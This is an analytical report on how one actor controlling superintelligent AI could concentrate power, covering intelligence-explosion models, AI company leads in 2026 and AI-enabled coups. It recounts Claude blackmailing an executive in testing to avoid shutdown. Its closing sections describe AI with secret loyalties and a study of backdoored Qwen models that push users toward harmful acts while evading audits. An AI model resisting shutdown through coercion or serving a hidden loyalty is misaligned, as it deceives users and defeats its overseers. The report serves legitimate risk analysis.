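# One actor in control of a superintelligent AI: how it could concentrate power, and the wars and economic upheaval it could cause

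## What does it mean for one actor to control a superintelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the major AI companies, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models had gone in about four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at those companies. If such progress continues, one company or government may own a system far more capable than any human well before anybody else does. Much of the early writing on this prospect focused on the fear that the system would escape its owner's control. A smaller and mostly more recent body of work assumes that the system obeys and focuses on the danger posed by the owner.

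### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. An AGI could prepare a firm's tax return and then look for faults in the firm's software, without an engineer rebuilding the AI in between. A superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including science and strategy. Chess programs are already far better than the world champion, but only at chess, whereas a superintelligence would also be far better than the best chemist at chemistry and the best general at strategy.

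Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) uses the term "powerful AI" rather than "AGI" or "superintelligence". He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accepts "powerful AI" as a stand-in for AGI, though a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields is well on the way to superintelligence.

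An aligned AI, in the sense used here, reliably does what the people controlling it intend, whether or not their aims are good. If they asked it how to cancel an election and stay in office, it would work on that as diligently as it would on designing a vaccine.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, making progress much faster. A laboratory whose AI can do its researchers' jobs might use it to design the next model, which would then design its own successor even faster.

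The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the last of the terms, decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to the chapter of his book on the subject, gives his meaning as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". One reader of the guide offered Cortés and Pizarro as smaller-scale examples, since each brought down an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that European diseases did much of the killing and that many local rebels joined the invaders. These replies are historically fair, but they offer less reassurance today because a modern actor with a large technical lead could look for local allies too.

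"Control" has no settled definition. In practice, it means deciding who may run the most capable model, on how much hardware and for what purposes, and what the next version learns to do. It matters a good deal whether one party makes those decisions. Grace points out that the copies of an AI could together outperform the whole of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different parties across society controlled different copies. Control of new technologies is usually spread out in this way. She expects circumstances to make it obviously better for a successful project either to sell its AI or to hoard it, but does not know which. She thinks the inventor of writing, for example, should probably not have hoarded it in the hope of seizing power alone.

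### An AI that takes power, and people who take power with an AI

Amodei compares powerful AI to 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate or statesman, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He lists several dangers that should worry a national security adviser. One is that these people might have their own aims and the means to dominate everyone else militarily. Another is that they might obey a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor". Mowshowitz thinks that if an AI system could take over, whoever controls it could too.

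*Misalignment or misuse?*, a philosophy paper from June 2025, presents the two risks in its title as a dilemma. If a very powerful AGI is misaligned, it may seize power for itself, since power helps with almost any goal. If it is aligned, the humans who control it gain power that no existing technology provides, and according to the paper, plausibly no human can be trusted with that power. Progress on alignment would then reduce the danger of misalignment but not of misuse, and could even make the danger of misuse worse. Someone who wants to seize power has a reason to hold back if they suspect the AI might turn on them, and they lose that reason if the AI reliably obeys.

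The aligned half of the dilemma moves rather quickly from "some people would have enormous power" to "catastrophe". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly objects that concentrated power alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts either has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. If a legislature or a court can still take the system away from whoever controls it, that person's character matters much less. Most of the disagreement is about whether a legislature or a court could still do so.

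The rest of this report assumes that alignment is solved, except where noted. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same assumption and argues that the danger of concentrated power remains, because AI that replaces people also removes the need for their cooperation. The assumption is a simplification. During testing, Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed an executive to avoid a shutdown, as the company disclosed and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounts. The danger of a person controlling AI can also overlap with the danger of AI taking control, since a ruler who leaves every decision to AI advisers may remain in command in name only.

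### Power, and how widely people share it today

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs adapt this in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. Their definition is useful because it also covers an actor whom nobody tries to resist, such as a company that pays most of a country's taxes and may get the law it wants without asking.

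Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three conditions, all of which must be met. AI must enable one actor, or a small group, to acquire the power. The actor must use it to severely disempower a majority of people. The resulting order must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A firm that earns a fortune from AI but still pays its taxes and obeys the courts meets only the first condition. A junta that seizes one country with AI-run weapons and falls three years later fails the third condition and, on most readings of "majority", the second.

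Entrenchment is the least familiar part of the definition because history has few cases of it. Rulers have needed generals and officials who could desert them, and even rulers who kept that support eventually died. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI might weaken both limits. Loyal systems could do the work of those generals and officials, and values built into the systems could outlive the person who chose them.

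In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar's simpler test is whether a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. A successful coup in a single country would be at most a step towards that, since no institution today, including the strongest government, makes all those decisions. In a post introducing the profile, Hadshar concedes that the field has no consensus yet on how to think about the problem.

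By her figures, the world is far from meeting the test. No country accounts for more than a quarter of world output, and no company accounts for as much as 1%. Walmart, which has the largest revenue, takes in $680 billion, or about 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion output. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because its revenue includes what it pays to suppliers, whereas national output counts only the value each business adds. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies. But the world is already unequal, since almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, and the three richest men own around $1 trillion between them.

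If everyone else's output stayed the same, a country with a quarter of the world's output would have to triple its own to match the rest of the world combined. A company with 0.6% would have to grow to about 165 times its size. A company that wanted to dominate the world would therefore need either an extraordinary jump in productivity or a route to power that doesn't depend on sales.

### How the idea developed

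*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, he added, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. That condition leaves open who would control the machine.

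The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the argument in the 1990s. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, later applied it to whoever controls an aligned system. He used the term "pivotal act" for the unilateral use of such a system to halt every competing and possibly unsafe project. Govind Pimpale recounts this history in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. Yudkowsky's readers discussed the pivotal act as a rescue, but it would also mean one group imposing its will on all the others.

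Bostrom posed the question in its current form in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether a single project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future, and whether it would then form a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making agency for the whole world. His answer depended largely on how far the leader was ahead of the next project, which depends in turn on how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. He also thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such a lead to take control, because people are averse to risk. Most governments would decline an even chance of ruling the world or being destroyed, though better odds would make them less reluctant.

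Grace's guide includes an objection from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a technical lead still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. That figure is if anything too low, since it would give the team the equivalent of a $10 trillion budget, less than a tenth of today's world output, and Christiano himself remarked that the team would have only a modest fraction of the total. But larger projects need smaller gains. A company that spends $100 billion would reach the same $10 trillion with a hundredfold gain, and a government that had absorbed several such companies would need even less.

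Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Bostrom does. An actor has one if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology while it continues developing its own. By this definition, a plague that spares only a chosen few would give a terrorist group a decisive strategic advantage, but not a democracy. The argument for including will is that nobody needs to fear a weapon its owner would never use. But a capability that one president would never use passes to the next, who might use it, so Bostrom's definition, which keeps ability and willingness separate, is safer to reason with.

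The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) popularized the question of how rival states might react to a superintelligence in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk at that year's TED summit. He asked listeners to assume the best case, a superintelligence that "behaves exactly as intended", and then asked what the Russians or the Chinese would do on hearing that a Silicon Valley company was about to deploy it. He reasoned that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a six-month lead would amount to 500,000 years of work. Therefore, he argued, "even mere rumors" of a breakthrough could make our species "go berserk".

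Harris's multiplication is correct, but he treats a year of thought as a year of progress, and factories and laboratory experiments do not speed up because somebody is thinking about them faster. At Amodei's 10 to 100 times human speed, the same six months equal 5 to 50 years of thought, and Amodei adds that the response time of the physical world may hold the system back. Fifty years is still a very long lead in weapons. Harris's point about rumours does not depend on the number, because rivals act on what they believe and may believe his figure.

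Amodei's January 2026 essay is notable mainly because he heads a company that is trying to build the AI he describes. Mowshowitz faults the essay for treating its "country of geniuses" as if its abilities would stay fixed. He argues that fifty million such minds would immediately start building better AI, so the essay understates how far ahead the leader might get.

### Who might be in control

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows that almost all global power could end up with a single country, company or even person. The literature discusses four main candidates for the actor in control.

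The most obvious candidate is a company's leader, since companies have the most advanced AI today. In a passage quoted by Axios, Amodei calls AI companies "the next tier of risk" after the governments he discusses first. They run the datacentres, understand the models best, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users. In his June essay, he gives the precedent of the East India Company, a business that took on many of the qualities of a state. Laboratories that reached superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power, according to *The AI Balance of Power* from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

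A head of government already has an army and a tax system, and would need only the AI. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies, and then AI companies. Mowshowitz calls the companies' low placing "curious", and readers may reasonably give the ranking less weight because Amodei runs an AI company himself. The worry about democracies is still concrete, because a fully automated drone force might carry out the kind of unlawful orders that soldiers sometimes refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe how a small group could take over a state in this way.

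The two may also join forces. In Hadshar's illustrative scenario, a company, Apex AI, automates its own research in 2029. The US government, fearing China, merges all American AI development into one classified project under a council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats. It also supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers, which quietly favour Apex. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while others have stagnated, and Apex and one other company effectively run the council without having seized it.

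The remaining candidate is a bloc of states. Amodei wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries, with each member keeping full authority over its own affairs. Pimpale observes that even a treaty could confer a decisive strategic advantage if it set up one international AI project and punished countries that defected. Such a bloc might dominate outsiders while its members still checked one another. Power within it would then be much less concentrated than in a company under one chief executive, at least until one member gained sole command of the shared systems.

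For any of the four, the number of people who control the AI can differ greatly from the number who built it, a distinction Bostrom drew in 2014. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Any of those people could object, leak information or quit. As AI takes over such work, a leader could come to need the consent of only a handful of people, even in an institution that looks the same from the outside.

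## How could a lead of a few months become an overwhelming one?

An intelligence explosion is the most likely way for a small lead to become a large one. AI companies already use AI for part of their research, which consists of thinking up a change to the training method, writing the code, running an experiment and studying the result. Once AI did all of this work, a rival a few months behind might make the same improvements later, but by then the leader would have much better systems.

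A lead of a few months could become overwhelming only if research kept speeding up and rivals failed to copy the results in time, and both conditions are in doubt.

### When research speeds itself up

Most analysts look at software alone, because a company can improve its software without waiting for new chip factories. They measure software efficiency, which is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI systems doing research on the same chips. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each doubling takes more work than the last.

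Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. If r is 2, the next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research, but twice as many researchers are now doing it, so it takes 4.2 months. The two after that take 3 months and 2.1 months. If r is 1, every doubling takes six months. If r is 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much research as the one before and takes twice as long, so the first four take 6, 12, 24 and 48 months. A 32-fold gain, which is five doublings, would take about 17 months with an r of 2, two and a half years with an r of 1, and more than 15 years with an r of 0.5.

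*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, concluded from past data that the feedback could outpace the growing difficulty of discovery, which would mean an r above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), written for Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, Ho and Whitfill made their own estimates and explained why they distrust them. They first used the number of published papers to approximate research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The central estimate was above 1 in all three fields, but the ranges were wide and, taken together, included values both below and above 1.

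They then estimated r from OpenAI's growth after 2022. Their figures imply that each year its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models tripled. If compute counts for two-thirds of research input, efficiency doubled 1.59 times a year while input doubled 1.66 times, which gives an r of about 0.96.

That figure is much less precise than it looks. It leaves out research done elsewhere, though language models have drawn heavily on academic work and computer vision. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies' own, so including it would raise r. Accounting for hardware would lower r by more. In the years Ho and Whitfill studied, compute grew along with the number of researchers, but in a software-only explosion the number of AI researchers grows while the supply of chips stays the same. On Ho and Whitfill's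 simplest assumption, this cuts r to a third of its value, which puts all their estimates below 1. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason for caution, since much of what analysts count as better algorithms may be better data, or a handful of changes that help only in larger training runs.

### Experiments take time

The formula has another flaw. In the example above, where r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into the first 21 months. Ho and Whitfill object that no number of brilliant researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

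Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* models one version of this limit with an economic formula in which researchers can only partly substitute for compute. If ρ, the parameter for how easily one substitutes for the other, is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. This ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. If researchers and compute start with equal weight, a ρ of −0.5 lowers it to fourfold, and a ρ of −0.1 raises it to about a thousandfold.

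Even if progress could speed up no more than 30-fold, a three-month lead could leave a rival far behind, because three months at that pace equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress. At four times the usual pace, three months equal one year, which is a serious lead but one that rivals in many industries have overcome.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that an r above 1 is not enough for an explosion. Two teams that make the same discovery contribute no more than one would, so extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work among them and combine the results. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. The tools for dividing up research, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, have to improve as well. If they improve as fast as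 the number of AI researchers grows, the explosion happens as in the simpler model. If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than technology in general, the explosion comes more slowly. If they improve only enough to sustain ordinary growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth won't keep accelerating.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share every experiment log. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies tend to think alike, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Hardly anyone has measured how far AI research can be divided up. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem to see when the extra agents start duplicating work. That seems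 a better use of effort than another estimate of r from old data.

### What three months are worth

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, observes that the top AI companies have been within a few months of each other for a couple of years, and that customers can more or less swap one company's model for another's. She argues that if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a gap of the same few months will mean a much larger gap in capability.

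The table gives the factor by which the leader is ahead, assuming that the follower moves along the same path, only later. To calculate it, we divide the lead by the time capability takes to double, then raise 2 to the power of the result.

| Capability doubles every | One-month lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2 |
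| 3 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| Half a month | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

The gap between closed and open-weight AI models is a real example of the slow end of the table. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, in human working time. Open-weight models trailed by about 4.4 months, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If task length had doubled every month, the same lag would have meant tasks 21 times as long.

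How much power over other people a factor of 8 or 21 gives the leader depends on what the factor measures. If it is the number of AI workers a company can run on its chips, the leader resembles a firm with a much larger staff than its competitors, and they have some hope of resisting it. The danger is greater if the leader's systems can do things that the others' cannot, such as breaking into any computer the others are defending. Cotra thinks there is a good chance of this. She says a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers could soon have systems so much better that no other AI would be adequate protection against them, but that this depends heavily on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence.

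If intelligence explosions have a ceiling, a follower that starts its own can eventually catch up. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every month for ten months, roughly a thousandfold gain, and then levels off. A follower on the same path three months behind has an eighth of the leader's capability for most of that time, and draws level three months after the leader stops improving. To make its lead last, the leader would have to use its few months of great superiority, for instance to cripple the follower's project.

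### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that a lead might become decisive even in a slow takeoff. He imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In the industrial era, he reasoned, a country thirty years ahead of all the others could have conquered them, since a single warship of a new type could often defeat a whole fleet of the old type. At 10 to 100 times the speed, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to those thirty years, and technology projects quite often have leads of that size.

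The leading project also wouldn't have to out-invent the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. It would then always have more to work with than anyone else. Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain the ability to take over the world in this way at 30% or more. To the objection that the other projects could pool their research, he replied that the pool would itself be a project that might get a decisive lead. That reply is weak for the purposes of this report, because a coalition of many rivals is much less alarming than one company.

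Kokotajlo later found a worse problem, and in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) he calls his original argument wrong. He had treated a stock of secret ideas as a fixed amount of time. Ideas that give a three-year lead at today's pace would give a lead of less than four months once everybody is making discoveries ten times faster. He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the time between them stays at three seconds. If 90% of the acceleration came from a strong wind blowing on both cars, the time between them would shrink dramatically.

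Kokotajlo still thought that a corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. Both the 30% figure and the thirty-year rule behind it are guesses. The rule also concerns whole countries, which have shipyards and steelworks, whereas a company with the same technical lead would need to find a way to get its weapons built.

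The car comparison also applies to Cotra's argument. Her gap in months stays the same only if each company's progress comes mainly from its own resources, as it does when its own AI systems do most of its research using its unpublished results. If the research depends mostly on published papers and on tools and chips that anyone can buy, followers get nearly the same boost as the leader and the gap closes.

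### How followers catch up

Technological diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors to others through trade, copying, hiring or theft. It is the main reason to expect control of AI to stay divided. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how much diffusion helps companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

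Followers have copied ideas quickly in the past. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several competitors produced their own within months. But leaders read followers' papers too. And even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. In a period of monthly doubling, that delay alone would give the leader back an eightfold advantage.

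A follower can narrow the gap with less compute through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its model Claude. One open distillation of DeepSeek's R1 model needed only about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. The copies also tend to be worse than their test scores suggest, particularly at recalling facts. Distillation requires access to the better model's answers, so a leader can prevent it by no longer selling its best model.

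Researchers who change employers take what they know with them. The leading companies can gain knowledge this way as well as lose it, and they pay better. A junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Automation could almost completely stop knowledge from spreading this way, because companies would need fewer researchers and, as Trammell notes, AI models will presumably not leave a laboratory to start a competitor.

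A rival could also try to catch up by stealing the model's weights. With enough chips, it could then run the model without paying to train it. Kokotajlo expected spying to speed up much less than research, because it depends on people working their way into institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. Stolen weights are useful sooner than stolen blueprints because they give the thief a working copy of the model, but only of one version. A thief with a tenth of the owner's chips would run fewer AI researchers, so it would start falling behind again that day and would have to keep stealing to stay level.

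Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the idea of a sudden lead is mistaken. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations slowly change how they work. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially where mistakes are dangerous and law or caution requires lengthy testing. A better model in a datacentre therefore does not give its owner much power until many other people have decided to rely on it.

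This argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals, armies and steelworks, all of which a would-be world ruler might need. It is weaker for AI research, where the inventors are also the users and can adopt a new model the day it works. Slow adoption elsewhere could even help the leader, if the institutions meant to keep it in check are still running on older systems. So the size of the lead depends more on how AI spreads among its makers, although its spread among other users matters more for what the leader can do with that lead.

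### The gaps in late 2026

The leading AI companies are very close. On 27 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led an index of several tests with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models. The next day, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By 18 November, Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI was second, and Google's newest model was third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

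Google's return also shows how fast a rich follower can move. In September its Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points higher than the company's previous large model and tied with GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Four weeks later Artificial Analysis changed its tests, and Argon scored seven points lower than Astra. Gaps this small depend partly on what the testers choose to measure.

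Score differences on Epoch AI's separate index can be roughly converted into time. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra was at 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was at 164. Epoch AI estimates that 8 points correspond to about four months, or roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the two-point gap would be about a month.

Open-weight models, which are hard to withdraw once public, are a few months further behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the date a closed model on public sale first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models lagged too. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024,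 and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* also describes leads that open up and close, with DeepSeek V3 roughly matching OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o appeared.

Open models trail closed ones by more on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on private ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private material in October, the gap between the best closed and best open models rose from 3 points to 12. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months in hacking and computer defence, the abilities a rival might need most urgently. Open models are probably further behind than the headline figures suggest, although still by months rather than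 years.

The feedback loop has started, but none of this looks like an explosion in capability that has left the followers far behind. Amodei's remark that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies concerns the part of research that is easiest to hand over to AI. Epoch AI studied a narrower measure, contributions to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the share of working days on which a contributor added a piece of code representing very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8%. That is a large change in a year, but code is only one part of research, and a fourfold rise in big contributions need not mean that AI improves four times as fast. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no agreement on how far the automation of research will go.

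The workshop report also notes that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them. The leading laboratories therefore have stronger models than the ones they sell, and none of the gaps given above include those models. Raschka compares models' scores and warns that the companies may have reached those scores earlier in private. Google at first gave both Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. If a company kept its best model entirely to itself, its rivals would have no answers from that model to copy, and the real gap could widen while public rankings of older models still showed a close race.

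## How could a small group use AI to take over a government?

A company's leader or a head of government who wanted to turn a lead in AI into political power would still need soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI systems could replace these supporters in an illegal seizure of a state. It considers AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can run robots able to fully replace soldiers, which no army has yet.

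### Why coups need people

In a military coup, officers use force or the threat of force to remove a government. In an executive coup, a sitting leader gets rid of the courts, legislators and officials who limit their power. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, very few of them in mature democracies.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and spent 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups. In *Seizing Power*, he argues that the outcome depends on which side officers expect to win, not on which side is stronger or more popular. An officer who hears gunfire near the palace does not know who is winning. He could be killed if he joins the losers, and he does not want to lead his soldiers into a fight with their own army. So he tries to guess which side the other officers will join,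 while they try to guess the same about him. A coup "has to appear to be inevitable", Singh said in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, so plotters seize a radio or television station early and announce that they have already won. If enough officers believe the announcement, they side with the plotters and the coup succeeds.

Ghana's coup of 31 December 1981 began with only ten soldiers, by Davidson and colleagues' count. They drove around Burma Camp, an army base outside the capital, calling for support, but got little at first. They shot dead an officer who argued with them. Over the next few hours, word spread that their leader was Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer who had already ruled the country for four months in 1979, and the men of the camp joined in. Troops took the airport, the army headquarters and the radio station, and the government collapsed. The original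 ten were too few to defeat Ghana's army, but they succeeded because most of it never fought them.

Expectations do not explain everything about that night. Brittain, in *Ghana's Precarious Revolution*, traces the coup to an "intolerable economic crisis", so some soldiers may have joined Rawlings simply because they wanted him to win. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, also thinks Singh gives too little weight to what soldiers believe in, and notes that seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In February 1936, more than a thousand Japanese soldiers occupied large parts of central Tokyo, and undecided officers were starting to favor them. The rebels lost that support when the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered it to put them down.

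During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the plotters captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Singh blames the coup's failure on the plotters' announcement, which a newsreader delivered without naming any leader. His explanation may be right, but it makes his theory harder to disprove, because almost any failed coup will have had some flaw in its message.

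Mature democracies are hard to overthrow because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, so hardly anyone would believe an announcement that a coup had succeeded. Machines would have no such loyalty unless somebody gave it to them. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Tom Davidson suggests that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10% of an automated army, provided the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

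### What AI could replace

Davidson and colleagues identify three developments that would make coups easier: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities.

A head of state, senior commander or chief executive could demand AI that obeys them personally, and use it to replace soldiers, officials or engineers. They could do this openly. A president, for example, can argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief because soldiers do. Today's military systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for staying within the law. Without operators, nobody has that responsibility unless the AI does. In one of the report's examples, an army rushing to keep up with a rival trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority if they conflict. Legislators,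 judges and journalists could catch the problem before the robots entered service, because the contracts and public debate would come first. But they would still have to win that debate against a popular leader, perhaps during a crisis.

An AI has a secret loyalty if its makers have built it to covertly serve a particular person or group. An executive at a leading AI company would be best placed to arrange this, although a government official, a senior employee or a foreign spy might also try. The plotter could then rely on AI instead of human conspirators. Unlike a human spy, one compromised model could be copied to fill a whole institution, and it might pass its loyalty on to the systems it helps to build. Auditors could detect the loyalty by testing the model, and colleagues could notice something odd in the training records. Davidson adds that someone might test a stored copy with better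 tools five years later, so a cautious executive might never feel safe enough to try.

Exclusive access means that a few executives or senior officials can use AI far better than anyone else's. They could demand it on grounds of security or productivity, and it would replace the strategists, lawyers, hackers and weapons engineers who would otherwise know about the plan and might talk. A leader with expert AI advisers might also learn in advance how the army's machines would respond to an illegal order, whereas a general who asks his troops whether they would join a coup risks arrest. Colleagues could catch this misuse by checking records of who is using the company's chips and for what. Outsiders would find it harder, because when Davidson and colleagues wrote, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

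How much a few people could do with exclusive access to AI depends on how many AI workers they could run, which nobody knows well. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion in 2030, based on dividing the computing power it might have by estimates of what a human brain uses. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. Because AI can work around the clock, the low estimate would equal about a quarter of that workforce, and the high estimate would equal about 2,500 times the whole workforce.

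Davidson also estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress in the first four months after AI took over AI research. That ninefold acceleration would be possible if research could speed up by as much as 30 times, but not if the limit were four times.

### Can a model hide a loyalty?

Researchers have already built AI models with narrow hidden loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 models. Each behaved like an ordinary assistant except in a narrow set of conversations, where it encouraged users towards extreme and harmful acts that would help one politician. It did so in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger this, and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. The results were almost the same across all three sizes, although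 the largest model had about 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Lamerton and Roger then tested whether auditors could find the loyalty by talking to the models. They tried five techniques and collected 30 answers for each combination of technique, model and level of prior knowledge. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a hidden aim or a secret loyalty, or even when they knew what triggered the behaviour. When they knew which politician the model favoured, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from the three main models, and the other techniques generally did worse.

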